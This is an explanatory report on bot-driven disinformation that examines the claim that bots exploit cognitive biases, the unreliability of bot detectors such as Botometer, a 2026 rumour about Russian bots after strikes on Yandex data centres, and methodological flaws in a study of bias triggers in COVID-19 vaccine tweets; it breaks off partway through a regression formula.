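# Mental Shortcuts and Bot-Driven Disinformation on Social Media: Authority, Repetition, Negativity and Similarity

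## Mental shortcuts, fake accounts and the claim that links them

Bot-driven disinformation is false or misleading content spread deliberately through social media accounts that software runs, wholly or in part. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to manipulate opinion online by governments, political parties, private contractors, activists and people seeking advertising revenue. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation during 2025, which used about 10,500 social media channels and websites in total. One in four incidents involved AI tools. The service does not monitor every region or language, so these counts are a sample.

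A popular explanation of such campaigns is that they exploit the mental shortcuts people use to judge what they read. In the *Scientific American* essay *Biases Make People Vulnerable to Misinformation Spread by Social Media*, researchers at Indiana University report finding many bots that exploited both their victims' biases and the platform's algorithms on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The claim joins two fields that developed separately. Psychologists have studied shortcuts in judgement for more than fifty years, while research on online deception is little more than a decade old and, as Allred, Richardson and colleagues observe in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), has made little use of the older work.

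### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. A bias is the consistent error that results when the shortcut does not fit the situation. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) illustrate the difference with eyesight in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object. This shortcut usually works well, but in haze it makes them overestimate distance.

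The paper describes three heuristics for judging probabilities and quantities. One is representativeness, in which people judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles the category. Tversky and Kahneman's example is Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. People think he is probably a librarian because he fits the stereotype, and overlook that farmers far outnumber librarians. In an experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a set of personality sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. By the rules of probability, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first group. The two groups gave essentially the same answers.

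Availability is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A driver who passes an overturned car will think accidents are more likely for a while, although the road is as safe as before.

Anchoring means starting from an initial number and adjusting too little. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune for participants, then asked them to estimate the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. The median guess was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An inflated asking price can affect a house buyer in much the same way.

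Tversky and Kahneman thought these shortcuts usually served people well. They also distinguished the resulting errors from wishful thinking, because their participants went wrong even when they wanted to be right. The judgements they studied were estimates of how likely, common or large something is. Deciding whether to believe a stranger's post is a different kind of judgement, which is the first problem with later work that borrows their ideas to explain it.

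### The scheme that bot researchers built

*Exploring Cognitive Bias Triggers in COVID-19 Misinformation Tweets* (Ng, Zhou and Carley, 2024) groups eight biases under the three heuristics and searches vaccine tweets for features likely to trigger each bias. Its scheme is the fullest attempt to connect bot posts with the psychology of judgement, but most of the biases in it belong to other areas of psychology.

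| Bias in the scheme | Heuristic it falls under | Where researchers usually place it |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | Representativeness | Patterns of connection in social networks |
| Authority | Representativeness | Source credibility |
| Popularity (labelled "availability bias") | Availability | Perceived consensus |
| Repetition (illusory truth effect) | Availability | Processing fluency |
| Emotion (affect) | Availability | The influence of feeling on judgement |
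| Negativity | Availability | Attention to and weighting of bad news |
| Cognitive dissonance | Anchoring | Motives for keeping beliefs consistent |
| Confirmation | Anchoring | Selective search for and reading of evidence |

Homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others who resemble them, concerns resemblance between people, whereas Steve resembles a category. Researchers observe homophily in who follows and befriends whom. The Indiana researchers in Scientific American accordingly discuss people's choice of friends under "bias in society", apart from "bias in the brain".

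Authority fits a little better, at least in part. A reader who sees a white coat and the letters "MD" and concludes that the account belongs to a doctor is reasoning as people do about Steve. But the next step, from "a doctor wrote this" to "this is true", concerns source credibility, or how far people trust whoever seems to be speaking. Allred and colleagues place both authority and similarity under source credibility. People give more weight to sources they see as having more authority, and they find messages from members of their own group more persuasive.

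Availability depends on how easily examples come to mind, while explanations of why repetition makes a statement seem true mostly depend on how easily a person takes in the statement itself, which psychologists call processing fluency. Hassan and Barber (2021) explain in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in everyday life. A newer account, which Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts in a statement, so that it seems more coherent. Neither account requires the reader to estimate how often anything happens.

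The phrase "bots exploit availability" is often used loosely. It would be accurate if a feed full of vivid stories about vaccine deaths led a reader to overestimate how common such deaths are, which a researcher could check by asking the reader for an estimate. A reader who finds a slogan more believable the third time they see it is showing a different effect, as is one who goes along with a claim because thousands of others seem to accept it.

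Cognitive dissonance also fits poorly in the anchoring group. Ng and colleagues define it as a tendency to avoid conflicting beliefs, which is a motive, and Tversky and Kahneman had set motives aside. The grouping was probably never quite settled, since the paper's supplement mentions a fourth group, judgement by emotions, that its tables leave out.

Ng and colleagues chose these eight biases because a computer could look for signs of them in text and in networks of accounts, and the scheme is still useful for that purpose. The more serious weakness is that they define the triggers by what an account posts, regardless of what any reader sees. In one of their examples of a repetition trigger, an account shared the same tweet three times and tagged different users each time. A person tagged in one of those tweets may have seen the message only once, but the illusory truth effect requires the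 same person to see it at least twice.

### False content and false accounts

Misinformation is false information, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Disinformation is false information spread intentionally. Allred and colleagues add malinformation, which is true information used to do harm. A claim can change category as it spreads, for example, when an operator plants a story as disinformation and a worried parent who believes it passes it on as misinformation.

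The intent behind a campaign is hard to establish from outside, and its content is not always false. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disinformation* that researchers have concentrated too much on content, and they separate the distortion of content from that of actors (who is speaking) and processes (whether accounts secretly coordinate). For example, a thousand fake accounts that post the same accurate statistic deceive people about how many others care about it. Musulan and colleagues likewise define inauthentic activity by the intent to deceive, and contrast persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, with manipulation, which often works through deception or without the person's awareness.

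Whether software runs an account is a separate question from whether the account misrepresents itself. A bot is an account that software runs, wholly or partly. Many bots don't deceive anyone. Scientific American gives the example of Big Ben on Twitter and describes most social bots as harmless. An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it or why, and a person can run one by hand. Researchers call a false persona of this kind a sock puppet. Operators can also pay clickworkers to post or click. Because clickworkers are people, their behaviour looks human.

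Mixed accounts, or cyborgs, fall between these, with software doing some of the posting and a person doing the rest. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) notes that nobody has settled how much automation turns a person into a cyborg, or how much human help turns a bot into one. *Social Bots* (2017) counts partly human-steered accounts as social bots, while *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) lists cyborgs as a type alongside spambots, social bots and sybil bots, which are automated accounts with forged identities. One team may therefore count an account as a bot when another would not. Regulators and platforms sometimes avoid the problem by looking at conduct. EEAS uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for networks of fake accounts, automated or not, that work together while hiding their nature.

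### From a post to a changed mind

The claim that bots change beliefs by exploiting mental shortcuts is a chain of five claims: an account posts a cue, the platform shows it to someone, that person notices it, their judgement shifts, and so does their behaviour. Different kinds of study can test each claim.

| Link | Example | Study that can test it | What the study leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
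| Posting | An account adds a doctor's title to a false claim | Content analysis of collected posts | Whether anyone saw the post |
| Showing | The post appears in a user's feed | Platform records, or logs from volunteers' devices | Whether the user looked at it |
| Noticing | The user registers the title | Eye tracking, recall questions, clicks to expand a post | Whether it made any difference |
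| Judging | The user rates the claim as more likely to be true | Randomised experiment with belief ratings | Whether the shift lasts, or occurs in a real feed |
| Acting | The user shares the claim or skips a vaccination | Field experiment that randomises exposure and records conduct | Which belief, if any, lay behind the conduct |

Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's posts reach 100,000 people, a fifth of them notice the cue, 2% of those change their judgement and a tenth of those act on it. That leaves 40 people. Changing any one of these guesses changes the total in proportion, so a large number of bot posts is weak evidence of a large effect. The order of the links is also a simplification, since people sometimes act without changing their beliefs.

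Randomisation matters for the later links because people largely choose their own feeds. Someone who sees many posts from partisan bots may already have been a committed partisan, so simply comparing them with other users could make the effects of that commitment look like the bots' influence.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) combines two experiments. The first randomly assigned Facebook users to see a post with no comments, supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each. It recorded whether people expanded the comments, reacted to the post or visited the organisation's website, which covers noticing and some of acting. Facebook's records did not show what people believed, so the second was a matching survey experiment on Prolific, an online pool of research participants. Other studies examine only the judging link. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement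 in Shaping News Perception* (2025) varied the engagement counts beside news headlines from none to high and found no reliable effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were.

When a judgement does shift, researchers need a common unit for the size of the shift, since one experiment may use a six-point scale and another a slider from 0 to 100. They often use Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. Suppose people who have encountered a claim before rate its truth at 4.0 out of 6 on average, while people new to it rate it at 3.6. If the standard deviation in both groups is 1.0, the gap is 0.4 standard deviations.

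Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure slightly, so Hedges' g multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4*d* − 1), where *d* is the total number of participants minus two. With 100 people, the factor is 0.992 and g is 0.397. With ten people in each group, g would be 0.38.

Ye and colleagues put the effect of repetition on perceived truth at g = 0.37, which they call small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated claim will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new claim about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect size does not show where on the scale the ratings shifted. A move from 2.0 to 2.4 gives the same g as a move from 3.6 to 4.0, even though people at 2.4 still think the claim is false.

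### Why engagement is not persuasion

Researchers can collect likes, shares, replies and quotes by the million, but they can get belief ratings only by asking people. Many studies of bots therefore measure engagement and treat it as a stand-in for influence. Ng and colleagues do so explicitly, reasoning that engaging an audience is the first step towards persuading it. That may be true, but people can engage with a post without being persuaded by it. *Multi-element Persuasion in Social Media Health Communication* (2026), which also relied on likes, comments and shares, lists as a limitation that these do not directly measure changes in attitude or behaviour.

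Angry and admiring replies both raise the reply count. People also share things they do not believe. Allred and colleagues cite work in which participants shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. The paper also notes that older adults share more false information than younger adults, despite being better at spotting it.

The people who engage are also unusual. Researchers writing in ProMarket found that only about 0.8% to 1.3% of the Facebook users they reached left a comment, depending on the area's politics, and that the comments did not reflect the wider audience's views.

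Direct comparisons of engagement and opinion change come mostly from political advertising. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* describes a test of 18 videos on progressive causes. The company took engagement figures from Facebook, measured opinion change in randomised trials with 10,000 people, and found no correlation between the two. Swayable runs such trials on its own platform, so it has a commercial interest in this result. *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*, in the trade magazine Campaigns and Elections, reports that strategists at Harmony Labs similarly found that more views sometimes went with less persuasion. A test of 18 advertisements from one side of politics cannot settle whether engagement with bot posts reflects persuasion, but it does show that nobody should assume so.

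Platforms recommend posts partly based on engagement, so a burst of likes can put a post in front of more people whether or not the post convinces any of them. Likes from bots can have this effect too. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate human from automated accounts among those that engaged with the tweets they studied, so some of the bots' apparent audience may have been other bots.

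## How bots are identified, and how often the label is wrong

Ng and colleagues used a program called BotHunter to decide which vaccine tweets came from bots, and most research on bots depends on similar software. Platforms can see private data, such as where a user logs in from. But *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) points out that platforms keep their detection methods secret. Outside researchers have to judge whether an account is automated from its public activity, and their mistakes carry over into later claims about what bots post and how far those posts spread.

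### From an account to a label

The best-known detector is Botometer, which Indiana University researchers released in 2014 as BotOrNot. In *BotOrNot*, Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) describe a service that uses more than a thousand features of a Twitter account to measure how closely it resembles known social bots. The features include the account's age, how often it tweets, the grammar and sentiment of its tweets, and how many followers its contacts have.

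The software needs examples to learn which features matter. Usually people look through a set of accounts and label each one "bot" or "human". Sometimes researchers label in bulk, for example by counting every account that posted a blacklisted link as a bot. The developers then train a classifier on the labelled accounts. Botometer uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts accounts with a series of yes/no questions about their features, and the program combines the trees' results.

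Botometer gives each account a bot score between 0 and 1, which its website displayed on a scale from 0 to 5. To count bots, a researcher has to pick a cut-off and treat every account above it as a bot. The most common choice is 0.5, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the pandemic. Other researchers have used 0.43 and 0.76.

Another approach, which needs no labelled examples, looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, for example by posting at the same time, sharing the same links or retweeting the same posts. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, note that such methods are often precise in one case but do not transfer well to others, because each team defines similarity differently.

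### Why a good detector still flags many people

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans. How far a researcher can trust its labels depends on how common bots are. The table shows the results for 1,000 accounts.

| | If 15% are bots | If 5% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots in the sample | 150 | 50 |
| Bots the detector flags | 120 | 40 |
| Humans the detector flags | 85 | 95 |
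| All flagged accounts | 205 | 135 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are bots | 59% | 30% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has more humans to misjudge and fewer bots to find, so most of the flagged accounts belong to people. If *p* is the proportion of accounts that are bots, *r* the proportion of bots that the detector catches and *f* the proportion of humans it wrongly flags, the share of flagged accounts that are bots is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

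Counting the flagged accounts also gives the wrong total. A researcher would report 20.5% bots in the first case and 13.5% in the second, and the same detector would report 10% even if there were no bots. To correct the total, the researcher can calculate the true proportion as (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). For the second column, that gives (0.135 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.05, the correct proportion. But this correction only works if the researcher knows *r* and *f* for the accounts under study, and the only way to learn them is to check a sample by hand.

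Developers usually describe a detector's quality by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bot will score higher than a randomly chosen human. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports an AUC of 0.99 for Botometer's fourth version under laboratory conditions. AUC doesn't depend on how common bots are, so when bots are rare, most of the accounts that a detector with an excellent AUC flags can still be human.

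### What researchers found when they checked

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran Botometer's third version every day for three months in 2019 on 4,134 accounts. These included German and American legislators, openly labelled bots, and accounts that Botometer's own developers had classified by hand, all of which should have been easy to classify. Botometer's AUC was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 its developers had published.

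The researchers then resampled their accounts to imitate a Twitter population in which 15% were bots. With a cut-off of 0.76, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, the same share as in the invented example above, but Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the only humans in the sample were German politicians, the share of flagged accounts that were bots fell to 24%. Botometer also scored 27% of the bots that the team had collected itself above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, so two studies of the same accounts could disagree because they ran at different times.

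Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might really have automated part of their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found one plausible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that the tool's fourth version was better overall, but they wanted researchers who use it to check its labels by hand.

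Botometer's developers had given similar warnings. On their website they advised against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot, and in their first paper they said that its accuracy figures would overstate future performance. In the chapter *Social Bots*, they recommend hand-labelling accounts from the discussion under study, and name Botometer as one of the best options when that is not possible. They also defend the tool as accessible, popular and extensively validated in the field. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) makes the same case. The developers and their critics largely agree on good practice, but many published studies skipped the hand-checking.

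Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, go much further and argue that this kind of research has mostly studied accounts wrongly labelled as bots. Part of their argument is that the best cut-off depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. If bots are rare, a researcher should want more evidence before calling an account one. A researcher who expects many bots can choose a low cut-off and find them.

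An earlier study estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in 2019 with the same cut-off and got 51.8%. They then examined the history of every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once, which by itself was enough to give a new account a bot score close to the maximum.

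Next they examined 121 accounts from a study that had counted nearly 198,000 bots among accounts tweeting about vaccines. They judged that 116 were run by people and showed no sign of automation. Their owners included paediatricians, public health officials and a trauma surgeon. The other five used harmless automation, such as a feed of science jobs.

This is good evidence that those two bot counts were far too high, but it does not support Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess that no bots followed the German parties. Finding none in a sample of 109 means, at the 95% confidence level, that bots could still make up almost 3% of the flagged accounts, or around 7,000 of the roughly 270,000. Gallwitz and Kreil also did not check the accounts that Botometer had rated as human, where well-disguised bots would be. Inspection by hand would also miss any bot that passes for a person.

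Hays and colleagues offer an explanation for why bot detectors do well in tests but badly elsewhere. On one of the most widely used sets of labelled accounts, a single yes/no question classified 98% of the accounts correctly, almost exactly matching the best published models. The human accounts in that set came from a project on how people tweet about natural disasters, so they resembled one another in ways that had nothing to do with being human. A classifier trained on such data learns how the accounts were collected rather than the more complex differences between bots and humans. When the team trained models on all but one of the sets and tested them on the one left out, the models performed poorly.

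### A network that the detectors missed

Bots can also go undetected. In 2023, Yang and Menczer found a network of them because its operator had carelessly let some accounts tweet ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT typically refused forbidden requests with a stock reply in which it described itself as an AI language model. A search for that phrase turned up 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters seemed to be people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and the researchers traced 1,140 accounts that did so. These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and politics was a minor theme at most.

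Botometer caught almost none of the ChatGPT-driven accounts that Yang and Menczer studied when its midpoint score was used as the cut-off. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts looked ordinary, with stolen selfies and a balanced mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily tell what the accounts were by looking at them one at a time. This makes checking accounts by hand, as Gallwitz and Kreil did, a less reliable way to test whether bot labels are correct.

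The researchers also tried OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, averaging its scores over each account's tweets. This worked fairly well on a test set with equal numbers of bots and humans. With the same cut-off, the detector flagged 815 of 1,986 accounts drawn at random from Twitter, or 41%. When the researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts, only a few seemed suspicious. Part of the reason was that even short texts such as "thank you" and "amen" received high scores.

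The accounts' connections to one another were much more revealing. On average, each had about 14 followers from inside the network, and any two were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of users who had tweeted about AI. But Yang and Menczer saw this pattern only after finding the network by other means, and they expected later operators to stop posting the giveaway phrase. A bot count from a detector that predates ChatGPT therefore probably includes many quiet humans and misses many accounts of this newer kind, and nobody can say in advance which error is larger.

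### Why most of the evidence comes from old Twitter

Yang and Menczer could do this work because Twitter let researchers search its archive and download follower lists through an API, which lets software request data in bulk. They warned that Twitter's 2023 decision to suspend free access for researchers might make the study impossible to repeat. X, as Twitter is now called, has since charged for access at that scale. It now shows where an account is based, which gives outsiders one extra clue.

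Instagram and TikTok were never as open. Researchers used to follow public posts on Instagram and Facebook with a tool called CrowdTangle, but Meta closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is available only to approved researchers. TikTok opened a research interface in 2023, first to approved academics in the United States and later to those in Europe. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying certain risks within the EU.

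The labelled accounts that Hays and colleagues examined all came from Twitter, as did those used to train Botometer. Most published figures about bots therefore describe Twitter before 2023, when a blue badge meant that the company had checked the account holder's identity and few bots used language models to write posts. These figures are a poor guide to X today, and a worse one to TikTok, where posts are videos and the recommendation algorithm matters more than who follows whom.

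### How users decide who is a bot

Ordinary users have less information than researchers and often judge by resemblance. Someone who pictures a bot as an account with digits in its name, no photograph and frequent political retweets is likely to mistake a real person whose account looks like that for a bot, much as Tversky and Kahneman's participants judged Steve to be a librarian because he fit the stereotype.

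People have also dismissed accounts with opposing political views as bots, according to earlier research cited in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Hays and colleagues cite evidence of the same bias among the annotators who label accounts for research, so a detector trained on those labels could inherit it.

Yan and colleagues asked 964 people recruited online what percentage of social media accounts were bots, and the average answer was 31.9%. Twitter's own estimate for spam and false accounts was 5%, while an academic estimate for automated accounts on Twitter was 9% to 15%. Participants then viewed 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, and labelled each one as human or bot without learning whether they were right. Afterwards, their average estimate rose to 37.8%.

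The participants also thought bots influenced other people more than themselves, and this gap widened slightly after the task. Their confidence in their ability to recognise bots explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy. Support for the strictest regulation of bots grew from 27.1% to 38.6%.

The first result is better supported than the rest. The experiment had no control group, so some answers may have changed simply because participants answered the same questions twice. Half of the profiles were bot-like, so anyone who took them as a fair sample of social media could reasonably have raised an estimate of 32%. The comparison with Twitter's 5% is also inexact, because the question covered all social media and people also use the word "bot" for spammers and fake profiles. Still, the average guess was at least twice the academic estimate, which suggests that many people see bots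 where there are none.

### The rumour about Yandex

In October 2026, millions of people saw a claim that could lead them to make this mistake. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres in Russia between 7 and 11 October, all run by Yandex, a Russian technology company. By the day after the last strike, X users were claiming that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right German party, of Donald Trump and of the British party Reform UK. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was among those who promoted the claim.

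The research firm Graphika, which maps online communities, traced the claim to a real chart showing that automated traffic from Yandex had fallen to 0.4% of its earlier high by 11 October. According to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, that traffic came mostly from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. The program is a bot in the sense that it runs automatically, but it has no social media account.

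Graphika then counted 40,365 posts from 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities on Sunday 11 October, down 4% from 42,040 posts by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities in the rumour had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

A widely shared graphic claimed that activity around the AfD had fallen by 56%. Facciani (2026), in *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, reports that a Polish political scientist who had shared it deleted the post and apologised after learning that the graphic was AI-generated. Facciani also notes that Russian campaigns often operate through networks outside Russia, which a strike on Yandex would not necessarily affect.

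Two Ukrainian monitoring efforts reached different results. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reported that the monitoring company LetsData saw no break in the activity of the networks it follows. A month later, Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, described a CAT-UA study that found that on 8 and 11 October, pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of the five topics it tracked. A dip on two days in some topics is weak evidence that the strikes slowed the bots when posting varies as much as Graphika's figures show, but it is a reason not to rule out a small effect.

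Graphika's counts also can't rule out that a few low-volume accounts fell silent, because they cover whole communities and the total might not visibly change. Checking would require data on individual accounts and replies, which platforms now make much harder to get. DiResta (2026) argues in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that this loss of access has limited researchers' ability to investigate claims about online manipulation in general.

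The Ukrainian outlet Texty connected the rumour with the Indiana experiment in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). It quotes DiResta as saying that the story appealed to people partly because it supported a comforting belief that their political opponents are not real. Many people also said that their feeds had become friendlier after the strikes, which may have been true for a reason other than missing bots. Facciani reports a suggestion that people engaged with cheerful posts about the bots' disappearance, and the platforms' algorithms then showed them more cheerful posts.

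## Which bias triggers bot posts contain

Errors in bot labels matter when researchers use the labels to compare what bots and people write. Ng and colleagues made such a comparison with tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from 2020 and 2021. A filter picked out tweets that looked like misinformation, and BotHunter attributed 1.77 million of them to bots and 1.78 million to humans. The researchers then searched both groups for triggers of the eight biases in their scheme, to test the hypothesis that bot authors deliberately write misinformation that exploits readers' biases to gain engagement and influence.

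The tweets predate paid badges and bots that write with ChatGPT. *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026), a PhD thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, repeats most of the results and changes some of the figures.

### The rules and the counts

Two experts trained to recognise cognitive biases labelled 800 tweets, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then turned the experts' reasoning into rules that a program could apply to every tweet. The table gives the rules as they appear in the thesis, with the share of tweets that met each one.

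| Bias | A tweet counts if | Bot tweets | Human tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (popularity) | Its author retweets or quotes the same tweet at least three times | 62% | 22% |
| Cognitive dissonance | Its author's stance on vaccines shifts to match the majority of the accounts the author interacts with | 34% | 10% |
| Negativity | It contains at least two negative words | 22% | 2% |
| Emotion (affect) | It contains at least three emotion words, or an image or video | 22% | 2% |
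| Confirmation | Its author posts three tweets in a row with the same stance, or it has two sentences with the same stance | 19% | 8% |
| Repetition (illusory truth) | Its author posts at least three tweets that are at least 80% alike | 7% | 3% |
| Homophily | Its author shares tweets from people with the same affiliation | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| Authority | Its author tags or mentions an authority, or is one | 0.06% | 0.03% |

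Negativity and emotion have identical shares because the researchers counted them together. This makes the 22% figure hard to interpret. A single picture satisfies the rule for emotion, so a tweet with a cheerful photograph could be included.

About 80% of bot tweets contained at least one trigger, compared with 46% of human tweets. Ng reports that bots used triggers 4.71 times as often as humans on average. This is the average of eight ratios of bot share to human share, with the merged category counted twice. That category's ratio, 11.8, is far higher than any other. Counting it once lowers the average to 3.7, and the median of the seven ratios is about 2.5.

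Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how much bots post. The thesis reports that bots tweet more than humans, and the rules for availability and illusory truth require at least three posts. Bots would therefore meet these rules more often even if they wrote exactly like humans.

The comparison may also be partly circular. According to the thesis, some bot detectors use retweet frequency as a sign of automation. If BotHunter is one of them, an account that keeps retweeting the same post is more likely both to be labeled a bot and to count as using the availability trigger.

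BotHunter's mistakes could make the gaps in the table too small or too large. In slides for the thesis defence, Ng gives the program an average accuracy of 55%, plus or minus 28 points, compared with 91% for a newer detector from the same group. Random mistakes would shrink the gaps by mixing the two groups. But if BotHunter tends to mistake people who retweet heavily for bots, the availability gap is too large.

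Because the rules are based only on what an account posts, three of them fit their biases poorly. Confirmation bias depends on what the reader already believes, so three anti-vaccine tweets in a row will confirm one reader's beliefs and contradict another's. The dissonance rule identifies accounts that change their stance to fit in, which suggests conformity in the author but does not obviously create conflict in the reader's mind. The thesis's example of a homophily trigger is a news account that tags another news account, but the rule does not test whether the tweet's readers resemble either account.

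### Other topics and other counts

Ng later applied the rules to bot tweets about Russia and Ukraine. Availability triggers appeared in 66% of them, negativity in 61% and emotion in 54%, while authority, homophily and confirmation triggers were rare. These rates cover only bots, so we cannot tell from them whether bots differ from people. The topic probably explains much of the rise in negativity from 22% to 61%, because it is hard to write about a war without negative words, and two of the search terms used to collect the tweets contained the word "invasion".

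The thesis dates these tweets to April–June 2023, but the topics it lists for those months include a summit between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, whose only summit was in June 2021. The tweets may therefore be about as old as the vaccine tweets. If so, they cannot show how bots behaved after language models became widely available.

Other work from the same group does not support a general claim that bots are more negative than people. According to Ng's slides, bots and humans use comparable levels of moral and emotional language. Ng and Carley (2025), in *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics*, found that bots favour features that are easy to automate, such as hashtags and positive terms. The nearly twelvefold gap in the vaccine tweets may therefore reflect that conversation, or the researchers' word list, more than bots in general.

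### How well the rules matched human judgement

On average, the program's labels matched the experts' 43.5% of the time. Ng calls this reasonable because random labels would match only 14.3% of the time, or one in seven. That baseline would be right if every tweet had exactly one of seven labels. But a tweet could contain several triggers or none, so the program makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each bias. A coin toss would get half of those decisions right, and for a rare trigger, always answering "no" would do much better.

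The authority rule did worst, matching the experts only 2.1% of the time according to Ng and colleagues. The thesis gives 62.1% for the same rule, so one of the figures may be a misprint. The thesis also gives two overall averages, 43.5% in one passage and about 62.7% in another. The higher average agrees with the individual figures in the thesis's table.

Even 62.1% agreement with the experts would not mean that the authority rule works. The rule finds authority cues in only 0.06% of tweets, so it could reach that figure just because the experts saw no cue in about 62% of tweets, while missing nearly all the cues they saw in the other 38%. If so, authority cues were hundreds of times more common than the study's count suggests.

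The experts also often disagreed with each other. The first two gave the same answer on authority for 60% of tweets, but on confirmation bias for only 33%. Two people answering a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the 33% suggests that these experts understood confirmation bias differently.

The researchers also tested the rules on the same 800 labeled tweets they had used to write them, which usually makes rules look more accurate than they would be on new tweets. The thesis describes the 800 as a 1% sample, although they are about 0.02% of the 3.55 million tweets. Its accuracy table omits cognitive dissonance, the second most common trigger among bots.

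Some of the counts are also inconsistent with the reported shares. Ng and colleagues state that bots posted 52,666 more tweets with authority triggers than humans did. But 0.06% of 1.77 million is about 1,060, and 0.03% of 1.78 million is about 530, a gap of about 530. The error probably came from treating 0.06% as 0.06 and 0.03% as 0.03, which gives a gap of about 52,800. Or the gap may be right, and the shares should be 6% and 3%. For availability, the paper gives a gap of 562,043 tweets, but its shares imply about 700,000.

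### Whether the tweets were misinformation

The filter compared each tweet with tweets that people had already labelled as misinformation, according to Ng, Zhou and Carley's poster about the study, *Social Bot Persuasion Techniques in COVID-19 Misinformation*. It used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and are similar for texts on similar subjects.

This method is better at recognising a topic than at telling true claims from false ones. "The vaccine is safe" and "the vaccine is not safe" share almost all their words, so their embeddings will probably be close together. The filter flagged 98.6% of the bot tweets as misinformation. It is unlikely that nearly everything bots posted about vaccines was false, so the filter was probably recognising tweets about vaccines in general.

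The researchers illustrate the illusory truth trigger with a tweet calling for safe and effective vaccines for everyone on the planet. Their authority example is a retweet of the commentator Eric Ding criticising the anti-vaccine groups that shut down a vaccination site at Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles, and their availability example reports that India had passed a million vaccinations. The counts are therefore better read as a description of how accounts labelled as bots and humans tweeted about vaccines, whether accurately or not.

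### Triggers and engagement

Ng and colleagues then examined whether tweets with triggers got more engagement. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome differs on average between tweets with and without a given feature while holding the other features in the model constant. They ran it separately for bots and humans, with retweets, likes, replies and quotes as outcomes. For retweets, the model has this form:

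ln(retweets) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₇*x*₇

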